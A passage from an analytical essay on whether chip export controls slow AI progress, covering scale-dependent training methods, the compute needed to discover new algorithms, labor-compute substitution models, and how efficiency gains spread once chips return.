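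No existing comparison isolates the effect of the embargo, but better data could narrow the uncertainty. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build one test set for all the leading labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs also disclose how they allocate their compute. If researchers knew each model's loss on a shared test set and the FLOP used to train it, they could compare how fast pre-training efficiency rises at Chinese and American labs. They could then check whether the Chinese rate changes after a policy change with a known date, such as the November 2026 rule on overseas data centers.

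## Experiments on whether efficient algorithms work at small scale

The sixfold yearly gain in efficiency comes mostly from labs that train very large models. A lab with fewer chips can use the same published methods, but they may save it less compute. A scale-dependent innovation is a method whose efficiency gain grows with the size of the training run. If the most important methods are scale-dependent, a lab that loses chips also gets less out of each chip it keeps.

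In 2025, two research groups measured the gains from a range of methods. As in the tests of Muon, a method's gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given prediction error.

### Removing modern components one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

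The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a model from growing too large or too small. Modern transformers normalize before each operation instead of after it. The AdamW optimizer gave a 1.67-fold gain over an older one that moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Jianlin Su's rotary position encoding gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer formula inside the feed-forward network gave 1.17-fold. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

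These gains do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also replaced four components of a modern model at once, so that it resembled the original 2017 transformer. Based on the separate measurements, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They suggest that an old component probably works worse in a modern model than it did in the original, so replacing one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributes. Multiplying the savings that DeepSeek and Moonshot report for their separate methods could overstate the combined savings in the same way.

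Before 2017, most language models used a design called the LSTM (long short-term memory). At this small size, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Other studies suggest gains of about 2-fold from mixture of experts, 3-fold from better data and 1.6-fold from better ways of cutting text into tokens. Even if all these gains multiply, the total is 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

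### The growing gap between LSTMs and transformers

An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size, so it has to squeeze everything it has read into that memory. A transformer can look back at any earlier token. To see how the difference changes with size, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of model at a dozen or more sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each, where C is training compute:

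LSTM: error = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

2017-style transformer: error = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The 1.9 is error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest falls faster for the transformer. If we set the two errors equal and solve for the LSTM's compute, the transformer's advantage turns out to grow in proportion to

C^(0.089 / 0.067 − 1) = C^0.33

so it slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes figures from the first version of the study. The advantage was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17, and the fitted curves put it at 91-fold for the amount of compute that researchers used for the first transformers.

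*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that transformers do better at scale because they process all the tokens of a training text at the same time, while an LSTM has to process them in order. Parallel processing lets a lab spread the work over many chips and finish sooner, but it can't explain the fitted curves, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations, not training time.

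The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how labs split compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others recommended using extra compute mainly to add parameters. With 100 times the compute, a lab would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 the Chinchilla study showed that the model should be about 8 times as large and the text about 12 times as long. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, this correction increases training efficiency 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP and about 18-fold at 10^24, so a lab making small runs would hardly have noticed that the old recommendation was wrong.

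### How much of the progress each change explains

The table shows their estimate for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute budget they assume for 2023. Shares are measured in doublings, as the offset is.

| Change | Gain | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Corrected balance of parameters and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they include | 2.6× | 12% |
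| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from algorithms could be as low as 20-fold. Moore's law alone would make chips about 32 times as good over a decade, so developers of very small models may have gained more from hardware than from algorithms.

The large total is an extrapolation that assumes the curves hold for another factor of 100,000 in compute beyond the biggest transformers in the experiments, which took roughly 10^17 FLOP. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction would put the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the study put it at 6,930-fold. LSTMs may also look worse than they are, since few people have worked on tuning large ones. But earlier work supports the direction of the result. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs in speech recognition.

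A bigger problem for our purposes is that the transformer (2017) and the corrected recipe (early 2022) both came before the first broad chip controls, so Chinese labs have had them all along. The study shows that the most valuable methods in the history of language models needed scale, but it doesn't show that the methods labs have invented under the controls need it too.

A single old invention can look like steady progress if its advantage grows with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical in which everyone switched to transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing else. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025 because models got bigger, the usual method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years. The post estimates that, apart from the transformer and the corrected recipe, improvements to the core training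 method since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

Small models have still improved a lot in other ways. The same post gives the example of nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Cheaper hardware accounts for perhaps 6-fold of that 600-fold drop, which leaves 100-fold for everything else, or 1.9-fold a year at a fixed and very modest level of capability. The post's guess is that better training data contributed more than better algorithms did. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so their figures for small models probably understate what a small developer can gain in practice.

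### Tests on a small GPT model

Sanderson and colleagues asked more directly whether AI could keep improving if governments restricted hardware. They compared each method with its predecessor at a low and a high level of compute. A method is compute-independent if it helps about equally at both levels, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at the low level but helps a lot at the high one.

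They first classified seven methods from published results, then tested five of them on two versions of a small GPT model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They measured how many steps a model using a given method needed to match the final error of the plain model. A model that matched it in 25,000 steps showed a twofold gain.

| Method | Class | Gain in published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
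|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
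| Last three methods combined | Independent | none given | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Two of the methods have benefits that this measure misses. Multi-query attention, an extreme form of the sharing that Llama and Qwen use, shrinks the KV cache. FlashAttention does the same calculation but moves less data inside the chip. It saved almost no steps, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

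The tests support the classification only weakly. Neither of the compute-dependent methods beat the plain model at either size. They hurt performance less in the larger model, which fits the theory, but that model is only about twice the size of the smaller one. Real training runs use up to hundreds of thousands of times as much compute. The test runs were also shorter than the roughly 600,000 steps needed to train this kind of model fully.

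The combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell by almost half between the two model sizes, from 3.48-fold to 1.80-fold, although such methods should help about equally at both. Two data points are too few to show whether the gain would level off or keep shrinking. At least one reported number also appears to be wrong. The larger model with sparse attention ended with a lower error than the plain one (3.418 against 3.542), which should mean a gain above one by the study's own definition, but the reported gain is 0.96.

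The case for compute-dependent methods rests mainly on the published results, which are uneven. The 11-fold figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing the chip-hours of DeepSeek's V3 with those of Llama 3.1 405B. As Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge, the two models also differ in data, number formats and many other ways.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) gives his own reading of the study, which he co-wrote. He attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to compute-dependent methods and calls the rest "small peanuts". He expects export controls to slow progress but not stop it, because a lab with few chips can still make the smaller gains.

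### The disagreement over mixture of experts

Both studies find that the transformer's advantage depends on scale and is far larger than the gain from anything else they consider. They also find modest gains from normalization and position encoding. Their totals for these small improvements differ (1.33-fold in one study, 1.8- to 3.5-fold in the other), partly because they start from different models. Sanderson and colleagues added normalization to a model that had none, while the older transformer in the other study already had an early form of it.

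The two studies disagree mainly about mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues assume it gives a twofold gain at every scale, because they could not test it at the scale of their experiments and found no clear answer in earlier work. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 7-fold or more and expect it to matter mostly in very large models. Forethought cites two further studies, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with scale.

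The evidence leans toward scale dependence. DeepSeek's early tests, though limited as evidence, also showed a larger saving for the bigger model (3.5-fold against 2.5-fold). If the gain at 10^22 FLOP is sevenfold, the total in the table above rises from 3,360-fold to almost 12,000-fold, much closer to Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold. This method also matters most for the scarcity argument, because DeepSeek and Moonshot build their main models around it.

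### Reinforcement learning and data filtering

Neither study covers reinforcement learning, which has produced some of the largest recent improvements. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too, though no experiment has measured this properly. One reason they might is that a model needs some correct answers to learn from. R1-Zero, for example, learned nothing about correctness from a question if all 16 of its answers were wrong. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will get at least one correct answer in 81% of groups of 16 answers, but a weaker model that solves it one time in a thousand will do so in only 1.6%, so a lab training the weaker model would waste nearly all the compute it used on that problem.

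Some methods help small runs more than large ones. Forethought cites a study in which removing low-quality text from the training data improved models trained with little compute, but with enough compute it was best to keep everything. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the advantage of the Muon optimizer also shrank as models grew. A lab short of chips might reasonably prefer such methods, and rivals with more chips would gain less from copying them. However, nobody has found such a method with an effect close to the transformer's.

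### Gains measured one year apart

Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that scale dependence has a huge effect on estimates that span a decade, because training runs grew so much in that time, but far less effect from one year to the next. He is addressing a different question, whether AI systems could improve AI methods faster and faster with a fixed stock of chips. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, against methods they were using recently.

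His example uses made-up numbers, as he warns readers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. With its 2025 methods it would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new methods look about three times as efficient:

10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

Part of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger. To exclude that part, the company can test its 2026 methods at the size of the 2025 run. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model that the new ones train with 10^25 FLOP, the gain at that size is 2.5-fold.

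Measured in doublings, about a quarter of the apparent gain came from scaling up. Davidson considers an effect of this kind small, but he has no data on how companies calculate their gains and asks them to publish it. His made-up numbers somewhat favor the opposing view, because the gain in his example grows by a third when compute triples, not far below the 43% that the fitted curves imply for the transformer. If most new methods depend on scale less than the transformer did, the correction is even smaller.

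His argument partly applies to export controls. Leading Chinese labs have perhaps an eighth of their rivals' compute, so they are much closer to the situation in his example than to the 100,000-fold jump from a laboratory experiment to a large model. But he considers what happens when compute stays level, whereas a shortage can leave a lab well below the scale at which its rivals measured the gain. If the gain in his example kept falling at the same rate, a lab with an eighth of the 2026 compute would get a 1.9-fold gain from the new methods instead of 3.3-fold.

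### How much of a cut one method offsets

In another of his hypothetical examples, Davidson assumes that mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as compute-efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Suppose two labs each lose seven eighths of their chips, or three doublings of compute, after which the large lab can still make runs of 10^25 FLOP and the small one runs of 10^20. If the shortage led both labs to adopt the method, the large lab's fourfold gain would make up for two thirds of the lost doublings, and the small lab's 1.1-fold gain would make up for about 5%. The method could fully make up for the loss of three quarters of the large lab's chips, but only 9% of the small lab's.

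The labs do worse if these are the sizes of their runs before the cut, because the cut also reduces the gain from the method. The table assumes that this gain grows by a factor of about 1.3 with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Run before the cut | Run after an eightfold cut | Gain after the cut | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.25 × 10^24 | 3.2× | 55% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1.25 × 10^22 | 1.9× | 31% |
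| 10^21 FLOP | 1.25 × 10^20 | 1.1× | 6% |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.25 × 10^19 | 0.9× | none |

In the last row, the method does harm, so the lab would leave it out. All these offsets are upper limits, because a lab might have adopted the method even without the shortage.

A rival with more compute can use the method too, and gains more from it. If one lab trains with 10^25 FLOP and another with an eighth of that, the first gets a fourfold gain and the second 3.2-fold. The gap between them, measured in the compute that the old method would have needed, grows from eightfold to tenfold. At the rates used earlier to calculate the nine-month lag for Chinese labs, that adds about a month. The real curves for LSTMs and transformers show the same effect, since having an eighth of the compute raises the avoidable part of a model's error by 15% if both labs use LSTMs and by 20% if both use transformers.

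The leading Chinese labs are near the top of this table, since DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro with about 10^25 FLOP. Even if a new restriction cut the compute in DeepSeek's training runs a hundredfold, the method in this example would still give it a 2.4-fold gain. A university or startup that trains with 10^20 FLOP would gain almost nothing from the same method, and a lab that tested it only at that size might never discover how much it helps at larger scales.

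## How much compute it takes to find better algorithms

The main objection to the idea that compute scarcity makes up for itself is that discovering better algorithms takes experiments, which AI researchers run on the same chips they are short of. This is partly why Kaplan values compute so highly. If the objection is right, a lab that loses chips also improves its algorithms more slowly, which adds to the loss instead of offsetting it.

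### What past inventions cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods that developers used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on. For each method, Barnett added up the compute for every model the researchers trained in the paper that introduced it, and noted what chips they had.

Many of the methods took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H800 could repeat them in 29 hours at the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no compute, generally because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, so checking the result didn't require training a whole model. Some of the methods that took little compute still needed many chips at once. Developing ZeRO, which spreads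 the data needed for training over many chips, took hardware about as powerful as 50 H100s.

Barnett then found that researchers could have developed about half of the methods under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. The share was also about half under a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough chips.

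However, the compute used to develop a new method grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding methods that took almost no compute. The power of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue, developing a typical method in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, or about 1,000 H100s running for a month. A leading Chinese lab could manage that, but few universities could.

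These figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests of whether a method works in large models. Those tests can use far more compute than the original research. DeepSeek's comparison of 8-bit and 16-bit training took roughly 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 500 times Barnett's figure for inventing FlashAttention. His catalogue also excludes the private methods of closed labs and everything developed for post-training. It gives every method equal weight, although the transformer contributed far more than any other. Half the methods could therefore account for much more or much less than half the gain.

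On the other hand, Barnett expects researchers under a compute cap to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, and he thinks scarcity might shift research toward methods that take little compute to develop. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* disagreed about how much compute better-run experiments could save. They were also unsure whether many small experiments could replace a large one, because some algorithms work only at large scale.

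### An eightfold cut in a simple model

A cap rules out some experiments entirely. A lab that loses seven eighths of its chips can still run most of the experiments it wants, but not as many of them. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* to estimate how much AI assistance speeds up research, but it can also show roughly how much a loss of chips slows it down:

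pace of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so doubling both labor and compute doubles a lab's pace. Doubling only labor multiplies the pace by 1.46, and doubling only compute multiplies it by 1.37.

An eightfold cut in experiment compute leaves

8^(−0.45) = 0.39

or 39% of the former pace. A lab whose efficiency would have risen sixfold in a year would then manage only a twofold rise. At that rate it would take almost three years to make up an eightfold shortage of chips against a fixed target, instead of fourteen months. To restore its former pace, the lab would need

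8^(0.45 / 0.55) = 5.5

times as much research labor. That is harder than hiring 5.5 times as many people. Greenblatt's formula measures labor by how fast the existing staff work, and he considers extra staff much less useful than the same staff working faster.

The exponents are Greenblatt's guesses, and he finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for compute. With a compute exponent of 0.3, the lab keeps 54% of its original pace and needs 2.4 times the labor to return to it. With an exponent of 0.7, it keeps 23% and needs 128 times the labor.

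Real labs can differ in compute by more than eightfold. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, so at least one of the two spent less than a twentieth of Anthropic's total. If that lab put the same share into experiments and had equally good researchers, its pace under the formula would be about a quarter of Anthropic's.

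### Whether researchers can replace chips

Greenblatt's formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, σ, is exactly one. If σ is higher, the two are substitutes, and careful thought can replace many experiments. If it is lower, they are complements, and researchers without chips soon run out of useful things to do. A more general formula covers both cases:

pace = (0.45 × E^ρ + 0.55 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

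Here E and L are experiment compute and labor relative to their levels before the cut. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and an eightfold cut in experiment compute reduces the pace to 1 / (0.45 × 8 + 0.55), or 24% of its earlier level. With unlimited labor, the second term disappears and the pace rises only to 28%. The table uses the same weights for other values of σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace after an eightfold cut | Labor needed to restore the pace |
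|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 53% | 2.1× |
| 1 | 39% | 5.5× |
| 0.8 | 34% | 26× |
| 0.5 | 24% | no amount is enough |
| 0 | 12.5% | no amount is enough |

The top and bottom rows come close to the two estimates by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. If labs can easily replace researchers with compute, they should have responded by using far more compute per employee, so Whitfill and Wu fitted

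ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

and found that σ was 2.58. In other words, each time wages doubled relative to the price of compute, labs used about six times as much compute per employee.

But a useful test of a new method may take more compute as the best models grow. In a second version of their analysis, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. They estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This implies that labor and experiments are almost perfect complements.

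The estimates differ because one uses the price of compute, which fell relative to wages, and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose. In both, labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. That growing share means labs were replacing other inputs with compute if its price was falling, but that they probably couldn't do without it if its price was rising.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed every lab in every year used one third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI's later finding that labs use most of their compute for experiments suggests the one-third ratio is too low, at least for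 recent years. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that experts disagree wildly on closely related questions. Someone could test which version is right directly by giving equally skilled teams different numbers of chips and comparing what they discover.

A lab can avoid the slowdown in the second version by making both its final model and its experiments eight times smaller. It can then run as many experiments near the size of its final model as before. However, it learns only which methods work in small models, and may miss those whose gains appear only at scale. DeepSeek did not do this, since it used three times as much compute to pre-train V4-Pro as it had for V3.

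### What happens when compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) considers a gradual slowdown in compute instead of a sudden cut. It forecasts the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. This is the length of the tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

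In their main model, algorithmic efficiency A improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is experiment compute, λ is the return to running more experiments, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Because ideas get harder to find, a lab with constant compute improves more and more slowly. Efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing too, and its growth rate settles at λ/β times that of compute. When compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version with human researchers, in which the time horizon grows 45% more slowly instead of 50%. By the same equation, if a lab's compute stopped growing altogether, its progress would eventually be about 90% slower.

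OpenAI's spending plans imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown means that AI first completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that level later and more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. As the model predicts, the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, but it leveled off slightly in the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive. The dates already look late, since Tadepalli cites METR figures from 2026 in which the time horizon doubles every four to seven months. The difference between the two paths is more useful than either date if compute rather than labor limits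 research.

The same equations show what a sudden cut does in the long run. Suppose a lab loses seven eighths of its compute once, after which its compute grows as fast as before. Its progress slows at first, then recovers, because the easier ideas it has not yet found are still there to find. But it never makes up the lost ground. With the values that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI (0.95 for λ/β and a weight of about a third on compute), its efficiency ends up lower by a factor of

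8^(0.95 × 0.33) = 1.9

That is almost one doubling, on top of the three it lost in hardware. A rival with eight times as many chips would then have about 15 times as much effective compute. At the rates used earlier to calculate a nine-month lag for Chinese labs, the lag here would be about 12 months.

CAISI measures a lag of eight months and DeepSeek claims three to six, so Chinese labs seem to have avoided most of this penalty. The simpler explanation is that they benefited from following other labs, though scarcity may have made them more inventive than the model predicts. Of the 17 methods Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from other organizations. The objection is therefore strongest for a lab that leads the field or whose rivals have stopped publishing, and fairly weak for one that follows closely behind.

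### AI systems as researchers

If AI systems can do research, a lab might use their extra labor to make up for experiments it can't run. Some evidence on how much these systems help comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the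 current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that figure.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of AI progress. Capabilities also depend on training compute, so if that grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labor and experiment compute. If the two are about equally important and experiment compute keeps growing as before, labor has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four- to ninefold.

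Under Greenblatt's formula, a lab would need a similar increase, 5.5-fold, to make up for an eightfold cut in experiment compute. AI researchers as good as Anthropic's might therefore restore the pace of a lab under export controls, but the lab would still be slower than its rivals because they would be using AI researchers too.

### How much credit belongs to compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. When AI lets researchers write and run tests faster, a lab has a strong incentive to give them more chips to run the tests on. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula to divide the credit. If AI multiplies labor by K, and the lab multiplies experiment compute by K as well, the pace rises by

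K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of that increase and compute for 45%. If we apply this split to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration, experiment compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%. A twofold acceleration in algorithms would then take only twice the labor and twice the compute, instead of 3.5 times the labor.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But Tadepalli points out that this finding doesn't cover experiment compute. One Anthropic researcher told METR that writing code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute. Anthropic did buy far more compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts its spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of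 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. However, that total includes the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't show how much went to experiments.

A weakness in Tadepalli's argument is that he assumes each additional chip costs Anthropic the same. If chips get more expensive as Anthropic uses more of them, or if it has to take them away from paying customers, it will add fewer chips and more of the credit should go to AI. He calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute, which he considers unlikely.

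Part of the disagreement is about how much of the speedup to attribute to AI. Anthropic may have needed the extra compute only once AI could use it, and METR may have counted the effect of those chips as an effect of AI. The distinction matters a great deal for a lab under export controls, which can develop AI that does research but cannot buy the extra chips for its experiments. Suppose AI makes researchers at two labs four times as fast. If the first lab also quadruples its experiment compute, its research speeds up fourfold. If the second lab's compute stays fixed, its research speeds up only 4^0.55, or 2.1-fold. If the second lab started with an eighth of the first lab's experiment compute, its pace would fall from 39% to 21% of the first lab's.

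METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Even if METR is right, Anthropic spends $10 billion a quarter on compute, so its experience is a poor guide to what would happen at a company that has to ration compute.

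### The chips that AI researchers need

AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a lab with less compute can run fewer of them. If AI did all the research, an eightfold cut in compute would reduce both inputs in Greenblatt's formula by a factor of eight and leave 12.5% of the former pace instead of 39%. The real loss would be somewhat smaller, because many copies of a model working at once duplicate some of each other's work and because people still lead most of the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. As that share rises, a chip shortage will increasingly reduce research labor too.

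Efficient inference partly makes up for this. A method that halves the compute a model needs per token lets a lab run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so DeepSeek's work on attention could also speed up its research. Tadepalli estimates that each time the total research done so far doubles, the number of automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can support doubles 1.07 times (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). If the true value is above one, and AI also becomes able to do new kinds of research quickly enough, progress can keep accelerating without new chips. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations.

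This is probably the best argument that a lab could offset a chip shortage with better algorithms. But his model leaves out experiments, and under Whitfill and Wu's second estimate the acceleration would almost certainly stall, because the additional AI researchers would be waiting for chips to test their ideas.

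## What happens to efficiency gains when chips return

Chip shortages can end when governments change their rules or factories expand. The diffusion claim is that methods invented during a shortage help capabilities spread faster once it ends. This could be true even if the shortage slowed the lab that invented the methods.

### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Training a model to recognize images in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model each year, which helps the biggest spenders too.

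They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts that money into arithmetic operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. An export control lowers f_h for one country's labs. A published method raises f_a for every lab in the world, including those with plenty of chips.

In one example, a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual all want the same capability. As efficiency rises, the large investor gets it first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor has a much better model, so it keeps its lead even as access spreads.

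The exception is a task with a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so better methods can't improve the leader's results much, and everyone else catches up. But in fields such as financial trading, even a tiny lead can be worth a lot because the winner takes its profit from the loser.

### A leader with eight times the chips

Suppose a leader has 8 units of chips, a follower has 1 and a small developer has 0.1. All three start with an efficiency of 1. The follower, short of chips, finds a method that makes training four times as efficient. It publishes the method, everyone adopts it, and later the follower's chip supply rises from 1 to 4. The table shows each developer's effective compute.

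| Step | Leader | Follower | Small developer | Leader's advantage over follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 8× |
| Follower finds the method | 8 | 4 | 0.1 | 2× |
| Everyone adopts it | 32 | 4 | 0.4 | 8× |
| Follower's chips return | 32 | 16 | 0.4 | 2× |

The invention narrows the gap only until the leader copies it. The gap is twofold again at the end only because the follower has more chips, since it would also have been twofold with 4 units of chips and no invention. The invention does leave all three developers permanently four times better off than they would be with the old methods.

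Suppose a capability takes 16 units of effective compute. The leader gets it as soon as it adopts the method, and the follower gets it when its chips return. The small developer needs another 40-fold gain, which would take about two years if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

If the follower keeps its method secret, it has 16 units when its chips return, while the leader still has 8. At a sixfold improvement per year, the leader would need about nine months to find a fourfold gain of its own, and the follower would keep improving in the meantime. The small developer gets nothing until the method leaks or someone else discovers it.

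The leader can also keep its methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. If the leader adopts the follower's method and also has a private one that doubles efficiency, it ends with a fourfold advantage instead of a twofold one. This case is probably closest to the real situation, because Chinese labs publish much more than American ones.

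The other big assumption is that nobody would have found the method without the shortage. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and the shortage only brought the method forward by three months, everyone is 1.6 times as efficient as they would have been for those three months and no better off afterwards. A shortage can also prevent inventions. If the follower would have used the chips it lacked to find and publish an eightfold gain in the same period, the shortage has left everyone, including the leader, with half the efficiency they could have had.

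### How methods and models spread

Export controls limit DeepSeek's access to chips, but at least one lab without that limit has adopted its latent attention method. Other Chinese labs began to use the method within about a year, and the French lab Mistral, which can buy Nvidia's best chips, used it in Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. The leading American labs don't disclose their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether they use it.

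Latent attention lowers the cost of running a model more than the cost of training one. A small company that adopts it can serve more users on the same chips, but it still can't afford to train a model as good as DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights (the trained parameters), so a small developer can use the models without training them. In the example above, if the follower releases a model it trained with 16 units of effective compute, the small developer benefits from a 40-fold gain in one day. *The Closing Window* estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few can run it. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026,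 describes open models as making advanced AI "broadly accessible".

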